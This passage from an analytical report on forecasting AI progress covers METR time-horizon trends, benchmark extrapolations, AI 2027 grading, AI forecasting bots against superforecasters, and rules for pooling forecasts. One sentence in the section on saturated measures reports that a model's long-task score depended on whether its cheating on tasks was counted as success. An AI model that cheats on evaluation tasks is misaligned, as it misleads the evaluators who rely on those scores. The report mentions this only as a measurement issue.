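That forecast missed badly, but it was still better than most people's. The same curve reaches 75% in late 2027, while LEAP's median expert expected that score by 2030. A real fit would use more than two points, because two are too few to estimate an error range. Choosing an S-curve made little difference here, since a straight line through the two scores gives 53% for September. The two diverge near the top, where the straight line passes 100%, an impossible score, in mid-2029, while the S-curve is at about 92%.

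### Tests on later models

A close fit to past data doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used a formula to relate general capability scores to METR's time horizons, and it fit 14 models almost perfectly (R² = 0.977). The formula predicted a time horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons than that, so its later measurement of Mythos was a poor check on the forecast.

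A better test is to fit the curve only to earlier models and check its predictions against later ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it.

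They compared six methods. Two went straight from an input, either the release date or the computing power used in training, to a benchmark score. The others first predicted a general measure of the model's ability and then converted that to a score. One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The other was a single number that summarises a model's results on the remaining benchmarks. These were the typical errors for record-setting models (root mean squared errors, in percentage points):

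| Input | Straight to the score | Through Elo rating | Through the benchmark summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The best method was typically off by about eight points. Few of the held-out models had set records, so small differences between methods mean little. Still, knowing the computing power did not help much, and in two of the three comparisons, forecasts based on the date alone were more accurate.

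Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts for January 2026, using release dates and Elo ratings. They can be set beside the medians from AI Digest's survey, whose respondents were predicting scores for almost the same date:

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

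On the first two benchmarks, the trend forecasts and the human forecasts were wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, so averaging them would have gained almost nothing. On RE-Bench the human forecasts were far more accurate, but the trend forecast was for models running with simple tools, because no public results existed for anything more elaborate. Better tools can raise scores a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. The researchers had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the growing practice of giving models more computing time to work on each answer, and the forecasts did turn out too low on two of the three benchmarks.

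### METR's trend and the choice of window

To measure a time horizon, METR has to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and averages the times of those who succeed. They start each task with no prior context, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

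The original paper by Kwa and colleagues used the period from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. The last column below continues each new trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 that METR measured at 5 hours and 20 minutes:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Forecast for November 2026 |
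|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that by November 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the line from 2023 was almost exactly right, the longest window gave half that figure, and the shortest gave more than double. This comparison is approximate because the figure comes from a press account and METR had changed its tasks again.

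In January nobody could have known which window would forecast best. Anyone who now presents the line fitted from 2023 as "the METR trend" is choosing the window after seeing the answer. Refitting with a different start date is a good way to catch this. If the forecast changes a lot, the error range should include the spread between windows. Here that spread runs from 19 to 93 hours, while the confidence interval for the middle window alone is 26 to 57.

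Changing the tasks also had a large effect. With the old tasks, the line from 2023 would have given 25 hours instead of 37. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress between them look faster although the models themselves had not changed.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes using the trend to forecast in real time. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised this to a median of 24, with an 80th percentile of about 40, because progress might have sped up. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 on 3 March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Two days later, Cotra considered the January forecast far too low and guessed more than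 100 hours. The November figure is well above the January median but well below the March guess. Cotra had revised the forecast further than the later evidence supports, in response to a very imprecise measurement of a single new model.

Some criticisms of METR's method have limited bearing on forecasting. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth rate the same. The analysis could not test whether METR's stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, which would matter for forecasting.

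*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted to a period that includes this easy stretch could make progress look faster than it was. This can't explain all of the recent speed, however, because the horizon grew from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 roughly a year later, all above the easy stretch.

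### When the measure stops working

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can still run out of tasks hard enough to measure it. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For many of the long tasks, the time a person would need is also only an estimate. When METR enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long.

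On hard tasks, estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for the model was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At a doubling time of 131 days, that difference equals about 20 months of progress. Widening intervals and results that depend on a scoring rule are the usual signs that a measure is saturated. A forecaster who sees them should stop adding new points to the fit until someone builds a harder test.

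A measure can also diverge from the ability people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from a general capability index.

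This gap is unsurprising because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR found that AI did substantially worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole. A constant gap would also be easy to correct, because one could divide by 33 and keep the trend. Naam's more worrying point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR-based line did. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but if the two keep growing at different rates, the METR trend will forecast real research work poorly, even if it predicts METR's own results well.

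In its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, METR has started to test models on work that calls for judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The software trend deserves less trust on questions about work like this than on questions about coding.

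### Biological anchors

The best-known early compute model comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. To estimate when someone could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy, Cotra used biology as a guide to how much computation the training would need, then projected how quickly hardware prices would fall, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow.

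The biological estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, for one human lifetime of learning, to about 10⁴¹, for the whole of evolution. Cotra put several other anchors between these and weighted them all by judgment. The weights matter because the lowest and highest anchors are 17 factors of ten apart. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in large training runs doubles about every nine months, which is a factor of ten every two and a half years. At that rate, going from the lowest anchor to the highest would take more than 40 years, before counting any improvement in algorithms.

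Cotra's 2020 median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In a 2022 update it moved to about 2040, partly because AI had progressed quickly and partly because Cotra had lowered the bar to an AI that could automate AI research. Nobody can score either date yet, but a ten-year shift in two years suggests how wide the error range should have been. More accurate data on computing power would not have prevented much of the shift, because it came from rethinking what the model should predict.

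### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, made numerical predictions about benchmark scores, the time horizon, company revenue and valuation, computing power, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded these predictions by estimating a pace for each one, with 100% meaning on schedule.

The scenario's predictions varied a great deal in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025 instead of June. Counting from the scenario's publication in April, that is about a third of the predicted pace.

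The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The 66% figure is the fairer measure of the forecast people used, because readers in 2025 saw the graph. The 104% figure is better evidence of how good the model was.

The headline figure of 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each category and then averaging across categories, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To illustrate the difference, suppose four revenue predictions are at 100% and one benchmark prediction is at 20%. The mean across predictions is 84%, but the mean across categories is 60%. Averaging by category makes more sense when predictions within a category tend to be right or wrong together, but someone has to choose the categories.

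The headline estimate of progress later rose to about 75% of the predicted pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90% in August 2026. The forecasters graded their own work, but these grades are among the few public checks of this kind of model. Although progress ran at about three-quarters of the predicted pace, the forecast did better than most expert medians from the same period.

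### Judgment inside the AI Futures Model

The same group's AI Futures Model predicts when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. METR's new data led him to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

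The shorter doubling time came largely from measurements. The lower requirement was a judgment, and at four months per doubling it brings the date forward by about six months. A mid-2028 median also depends on a third, less visible assumption, that doublings will get shorter. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and steady doubling every four months would not bring it to a working year of 2,000 hours until autumn 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that people disagree strongly about whether doublings will shorten and that this can change the answer enormously.

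In August the group added two other ways to set the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. The simple version of the coding method takes three numbers. With a current speed-up *u*, a required speed-up *U* and a doubling time *d* for the part above 1, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo used a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. But estimates of the current speed-up differ widely. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Using 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and using 4 moves it to September 2027.

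Changing one input at a time is the simplest way to see where a compute model depends on judgment. If reasonable values of a single input move the date by 20 months, the forecast is partly the opinion of whoever chose that input. The group's own forecasts, which build on the same model, also vary with the forecaster. In August their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and their 90th percentiles ran from 2030 to 2070. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but he had chosen the inputs to all of them.

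### The break in the trend in 2026

Anthropic's internal capability index rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. This was the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), as summarised by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A line fitted to the year before October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the rise that followed.

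That figure warrants caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. "Twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the index is an equal step in ability, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps.

The finding was also unlikely under the AI Futures Model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. METR's estimate of the total acceleration is uncertain, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, so the miss may be smaller than it looks. If the 1.7 is right, though, the speed-up came five months earlier than in AI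 2027, the scenario that most other measures had lagged behind.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date deserves less weight than its apparent precision suggests, because it comes from a small and unusual set of simulated futures and the authors could not say with confidence why the model had gone wrong.

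People have also found it hard to predict when a trend will break. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls fairly strong arguments for a jump to an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, which did not happen. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once a particular kind of training took up a large share of computing budgets. According to Faisal, the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months by November 2026.

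A break is easier to recognise once it has begun, because results start to fall outside the forecast range on the same side. If an 80% range is accurate, about one result in ten should land above it, and two in a row should do so only about one time in a hundred if the results are independent. Results from models that share a new training method are not independent, so two high results in a row are weaker evidence of a break than this figure implies. A forecaster who sees such results can extend both the old line and a line fitted to the newer data, and give each a probability.

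## How AI forecasting systems have done and whether they add information

An AI forecasting system can read the trend lines, expert surveys and prediction markets before it makes a forecast. This could make it the best informed of the algorithmic models, but it also means that its forecast may add little to a pool that already includes those sources.

### How a system produces a forecast

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that answers yes-or-no questions in four steps:

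1. Ten runs of a language model research the question separately. Each run chooses its own search queries and uses the results to decide what to look up next.
2. Each run ends with a probability, and the system averages the ten.
3. A supervising model reads the ten explanations, finds points where they disagree, such as the right base rate, and runs more searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only if it rates its confidence as high.
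4. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

The last step moves forecasts away from 50% because language models hedge, giving 60%, for example, when the evidence supports 85%. It multiplies the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. The Brier score then improves from 0.09 to 0.04 if the event happens but worsens from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't, so the step helps only when the original forecasts are usually on the right side of 50%.

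Other systems vary this method. Cassi AI's system breaks the question into sub-questions, filters the news it finds for relevance and recency, and then gives the result to several different models.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the Bridgewater system scored 0.123 without search and 0.114 with it, before the last two steps (lower is better). A single run with search scored 0.118. The complete system scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster, a difference that could easily be chance. The system stayed slightly ahead when the formula was also applied to the human forecasts, a test that the study comparing volunteers with intelligence analysts did not include.

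These questions had already closed, so a search could turn up an article that revealed the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that this happened in about 1.65% of search results, and removing every suspicious case hardly changed the score. They also tested the system on 64 questions whose answers nobody knew yet. It scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than if it had answered 50% every time. The market price scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show whether the system with search was better than the market.

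### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench tests systems on questions that are still open. Each round has 250 "dataset" questions, which a template generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and 250 "market" questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, considers the market questions a better test of judgment because many are about one-off events. Language models have an advantage on the dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of data.

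When the institute announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, Cassi's system was in the lead and also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15. These results are compatible with equal accuracy or a modest lead for either side.

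The systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, and a lower result is better. Dominus (2026) works through this calculation for the superforecasters in *The Copier Line*. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, their median forecasts scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's is −0.022. The gap of about 0.005 is much smaller than the 95% interval around each score, which is about 0.035 wide.

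Good Judgment rejected the announcement in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the comparison sets improving AI systems against a "frozen" snapshot of superforecasters who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It also complained that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need little more than a sports database.

The baseline's age matters less than it seems, because the benchmark compares each forecaster with the market on the same questions. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters got unusually easy or hard questions, and correcting for this barely changed their score. But a 2024 baseline can't show how well superforecasters do today, when many of them use AI in their own research. The complaint about working alone is partly right, because the human score is a median of about eight people per question, which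 includes the benefit of averaging but little of the benefit of discussion. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its own comparison is becoming less reliable. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Headline scores from different months are also hard to compare, because the benchmark's published scale depends on the whole pool of questions. Between April and August 2026 the questions in the pool became harder, so the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 (higher is better), even though their forecasts had not changed.

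### Metaculus Pros against bots

Metaculus's contests avoid most of these problems because its Pros and the AI systems, which it calls bots, answer the same questions within the same few days. For the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus picked the ten best of 173 bots by their results on one set of questions, then compared them with ten Pros on 99 other questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

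For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*b* ÷ *p*)

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave it 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of −1.25 means about 1% less. These are the averages for each contest:

| Contest | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval |
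|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Pros clearly won three of the first four contests, but neither of the 2026 results is statistically significant. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that the best humans were still ahead by a large margin. That was true of the results available then, but the spring analysis came out in September. The bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be noise, but the change from spring to summer could easily be noise.

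Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. The Pros' team also did better than the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, but the bot team tended to win by larger margins when it won. Since the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, this suggests that they sometimes caught something the Pros had missed. A direct test of whether the bots add information would be to average the two teams' forecasts and see whether the result beats the Pros alone.

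Combining a few bots improves the forecast, but combining many doesn't. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots dragged the forecast down, and the good ones are not fully independent. Among the bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey, the ten with the best results all used a recent GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. If that model misjudges a question, all nine may make the same mistake.

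Bots may enter the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest for people, but they can't win prizes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, and that on 20 August bots held first place and four other top-ten places in the summer Cup, which was still under way. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and had thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best forecasters, compares these placings to exhibition results. The leaderboard ranks individuals, so it can't show whether a team of Pros would have done better, and with many entrants the winner has usually had some luck. The Cup is good evidence that the best systems now rank among strong human forecasters, but weak evidence about whether the systems or those humans are more accurate.

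### Forecasts that follow the market

ForecastBench gives everyone who answers a market question the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus analysed 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. In that analysis, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price provided, and none did significantly better after a correction for the 527 tests.

That comparison puts entries at a disadvantage because the benchmark's adjustment uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompt (0.077 against 0.084). An entry that copied the older price would therefore tend to score worse than the market. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

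The correction for multiple tests matters because some entries will beat the market by luck. About 90 of the 527 could plausibly be as good as the market, and if none of them had a real advantage, about two would still appear to have one. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster were the only two that did. Dominus thinks it fair to read these two results without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human comparison group, but it doesn't really hold for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had ranked first on largely the same data.

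ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without the price. This is how they compare on its published scale for market questions, using August figures:

| Forecast | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 50 |
| ForecastBench's models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's models, price shown | 68.1 |
| An exact copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Median superforecaster | 75.6 |
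| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the simple models were barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Nearly all their apparent skill came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts worse on balance.

Some of the highest-ranked entries also stay close to the market. One anonymous system in the top 30 gave a forecast within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. A system's own research can lead to a forecast near the price, so a close match doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right, but as a group they improved on the market's forecasts.

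Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". According to Good Judgment, superforecasters beat the market, and before the September 2025 meeting they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Being right at 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01, so that meeting alone shows very little.

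Some developers report much better results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. This doesn't necessarily contradict the analysis of ForecastBench, because a trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong, while the benchmark scores every question. But such reports may be unrepresentative, since developers whose systems lost money have less reason to share their results.

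### What copying does to a pool

In the running example, superforecasters give 25%, domain experts 5% and a trend line 60%, and equal weights give 30%. Suppose someone adds an AI forecasting system as a fourth source, and it has simply copied one of the other three:

| The system copies | Its forecast | Equal weights on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 24% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 29% |
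| Trend line | 60% | 38% |

The pooled forecast can end up anywhere from 24% to 38% although no new information has been added. The copied source's share of the pool rises from a third to a half, and which source gets copied depends on what the system read. Copying also makes the pool look better supported than it is, because two of the four sources now agree. Partial copying has the same effect to a smaller degree. The next section works this out for correlated sources in general.

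Like the weaker epidemic model, an AI system that does its own research can improve a combined forecast even if its own score is worse. Alur and colleagues' system forecast 322 questions from a busy prediction market, each at five dates. The market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, where lower is better. The best-fitting combination weighted the market 0.67 and the system 0.33, and scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's weight is uncertain, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.47, but it is probably not zero.

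They found the opposite on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where the system had seen the market price. The system scored 0.075, while the price alone scored 0.096. The best-fitting combination gave the system a weight of 0.87 and scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone, as one would expect if the system had already used the price. The weights are very uncertain with so few questions, but these results don't suggest that counting the price a second time would help.

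Hiding the market price made the system less accurate on these questions, but its score of 0.085 was still better than the market's. So a system with good search can make useful forecasts without seeing the crowd's forecast, which ForecastBench's simple models could not do. This matters for AI capabilities because many of the questions people care about have no active market to copy from.

Human forecasters are also making the sources harder to separate. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. If superforecasters consult an AI system that uses data from a prediction market where other superforecasters trade, the forecasts from the superforecasters, the AI system and the market may seem separate but rest on much the same evidence.

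### Whether the record applies to AI capabilities

Metaculus lists artificial intelligence as one of 17 question categories in the spring contest but doesn't give its share. If the categories were equally common, about six of the 99 questions would have been about AI. The AI questions it gives as examples were about companies and governments rather than what AI can do: whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing and whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. All the contest's questions were due to resolve by May 2026, at most a few months ahead. ForecastBench's dataset questions come from conflict records, economic and financial data, and Wikipedia, none of which specialises in AI capabilities.

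Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of scientific progress, which are closer to this report's subject. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, they turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight disciplines, into forecasting questions. They tested six models on them and report results for events after each model's training data ended. When asked which of four technical approaches to a problem would succeed, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

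The yes-or-no questions were unusually hard. In one, a model had to say whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the painkilling effect of opioids without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to this version, which was true, and "yes" to a version altered to be false. Telling such statements apart requires guessing the details of an unpublished experiment. Predicting whether AI will score 80% on a known benchmark by next June is easier, because there are earlier scores to extrapolate. The main results probably underestimate what a full forecasting system could do, because the models worked without search. Giving them web search restricted to earlier material improved their answers, but the answers remained poor.

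All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for the older GPT-4o. Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the events. They included only advances that had happened by March 2026, which left out those that were taking longer than expected, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic on this set.

Still, an error in this direction would be a serious problem for AI questions, because superforecasters and experts have mostly made the same error about benchmarks. A system that shares it would make the human mistake look like a consensus instead of correcting it. A system's prompt can make this worse. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes the reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice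 for elections and wars, but it would have harmed forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2022 to 2025.

A model's training date also matters more for AI questions. A model whose training data ended a year ago may treat an outdated system as the best available unless its search finds a newer one. Before using such a forecast, it is worth checking that its explanation gives the current best score and the right resolution rule.

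### When to count a system as its own source

An AI forecasting system should not see the other forecasts. They should be left out of its prompt, and its search should exclude prediction markets, expert surveys and published timelines, as Alur and colleagues did with market sites. Its forecast should count as a separate source if its explanation relies on evidence such as recent scores, release dates or spending, and if it has a scored record on questions with a similar lead time. Several systems built on the same language model should share one source's weight, and the median of a few good systems is better than an average of everything available.

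A system that has seen the other forecasts should be treated as a summary of them. It can replace those forecasts, which is useful when there is no time to collect them separately, but it should not be pooled with them. If it saw only a market price, the pool should include either the system's forecast or the price, whichever has the better record on similar questions.

An AI forecasting system that works from the data can often count as an independent source on a benchmark result due within a year, though the evidence for this is weaker than its contest results might suggest. Its forecast of when AGI will arrive rarely counts as independent, because without the published timelines it has little to work from except trend lines and general arguments that it learned in training from people whose forecasts are already in the pool.

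## Turning track records into weights

Someone who has matched the questions and read the records still has to choose a pooling rule, a weight for each source and perhaps a correction for bias. Weights can only move the combined forecast between the lowest and highest source forecasts. Moving it outside that range requires either extremizing, which pushes the pooled forecast toward 0 or 1, or correcting a source's forecasts before pooling.

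### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The most common rule is the weighted average of probabilities used so far, also known as the linear pool. The main alternative converts each probability to log odds, takes the weighted average *L*, and converts the result back to a probability:

*L* = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)) + … + *w*ₙ ln(*p*ₙ ÷ (1 − *p*ₙ))

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*L*)

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 5.45%. Averaging the log odds, −3.75 and −2.36, gives −3.06, or about 4.5%. The two methods differ more when the forecasts are further apart. In the running example of 25%, 5% and 60%, averaging probabilities gives 30% and averaging log odds gives 23%.

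Log odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 33% to 50%. An extreme forecast therefore has more influence on the pooled forecast, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled forecast zero.

Whether to average probabilities or log odds depends on why the sources disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If one expert is right and the other is mistaken, the answer is the plain average, 5.5%, rather than the 3.2% from averaging log odds. If each expert instead holds part of the evidence, log odds are more natural, because separate pieces of evidence add up on that scale.

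Many disputes about AI are over whether a trend will continue. When a trend line implies a 60% probability and experts say 5%, that is usually what they disagree about, and one of them will turn out to be badly wrong. This favours averaging the probabilities.

### Averaging dates and amounts

For dates and amounts, the simplest method is to average the quantiles. If *Q*ᵢ(*q*) is source *i*'s quantile at level *q*, the pooled quantile is

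*Q*(*q*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*q*) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*q*)

Averaging two median dates is a case of averaging experts' quantiles, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) call a common and rather severe mistake in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. Suppose one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, where both experts thought the value was very unlikely to fall.

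The alternative to averaging the sources' medians is to average the probabilities they give for each date or amount, then read the median off the combined curve. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined probabilities was close to the true figure of 200. A few very high guesses greatly raise an average of medians but only lengthen the upper tail of a combined curve.

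Averaging probabilities also keeps the disagreement visible. Suppose one source expects a capability in 2028 with a standard deviation of two years, and another expects it in 2036 with a standard deviation of four. If both curves are bell-shaped, averaging quantiles gives 2032 with a standard deviation of three years. Averaging probabilities also centres on 2032, but with a standard deviation of about five, because the variance includes the distance between the sources:

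σ² = Σ *w*ᵢσᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

This extra width can make the combined forecast underconfident when the individual forecasts are well calibrated, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research. That problem led one group of researchers to recommend averaging quantiles instead. When the individual forecasts are overconfident, the extra width improves calibration. Superforecasters and experts both gave ranges that were too narrow for AI benchmarks in 2022, so the wider result is safer for AI.

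Pooling probabilities for each year is also more practical than averaging quantile dates. A source that gives an event only an 80% chance of happening before 2100 may have no date for its 90% quantile, but it still has a probability for each year.

### Extremizing

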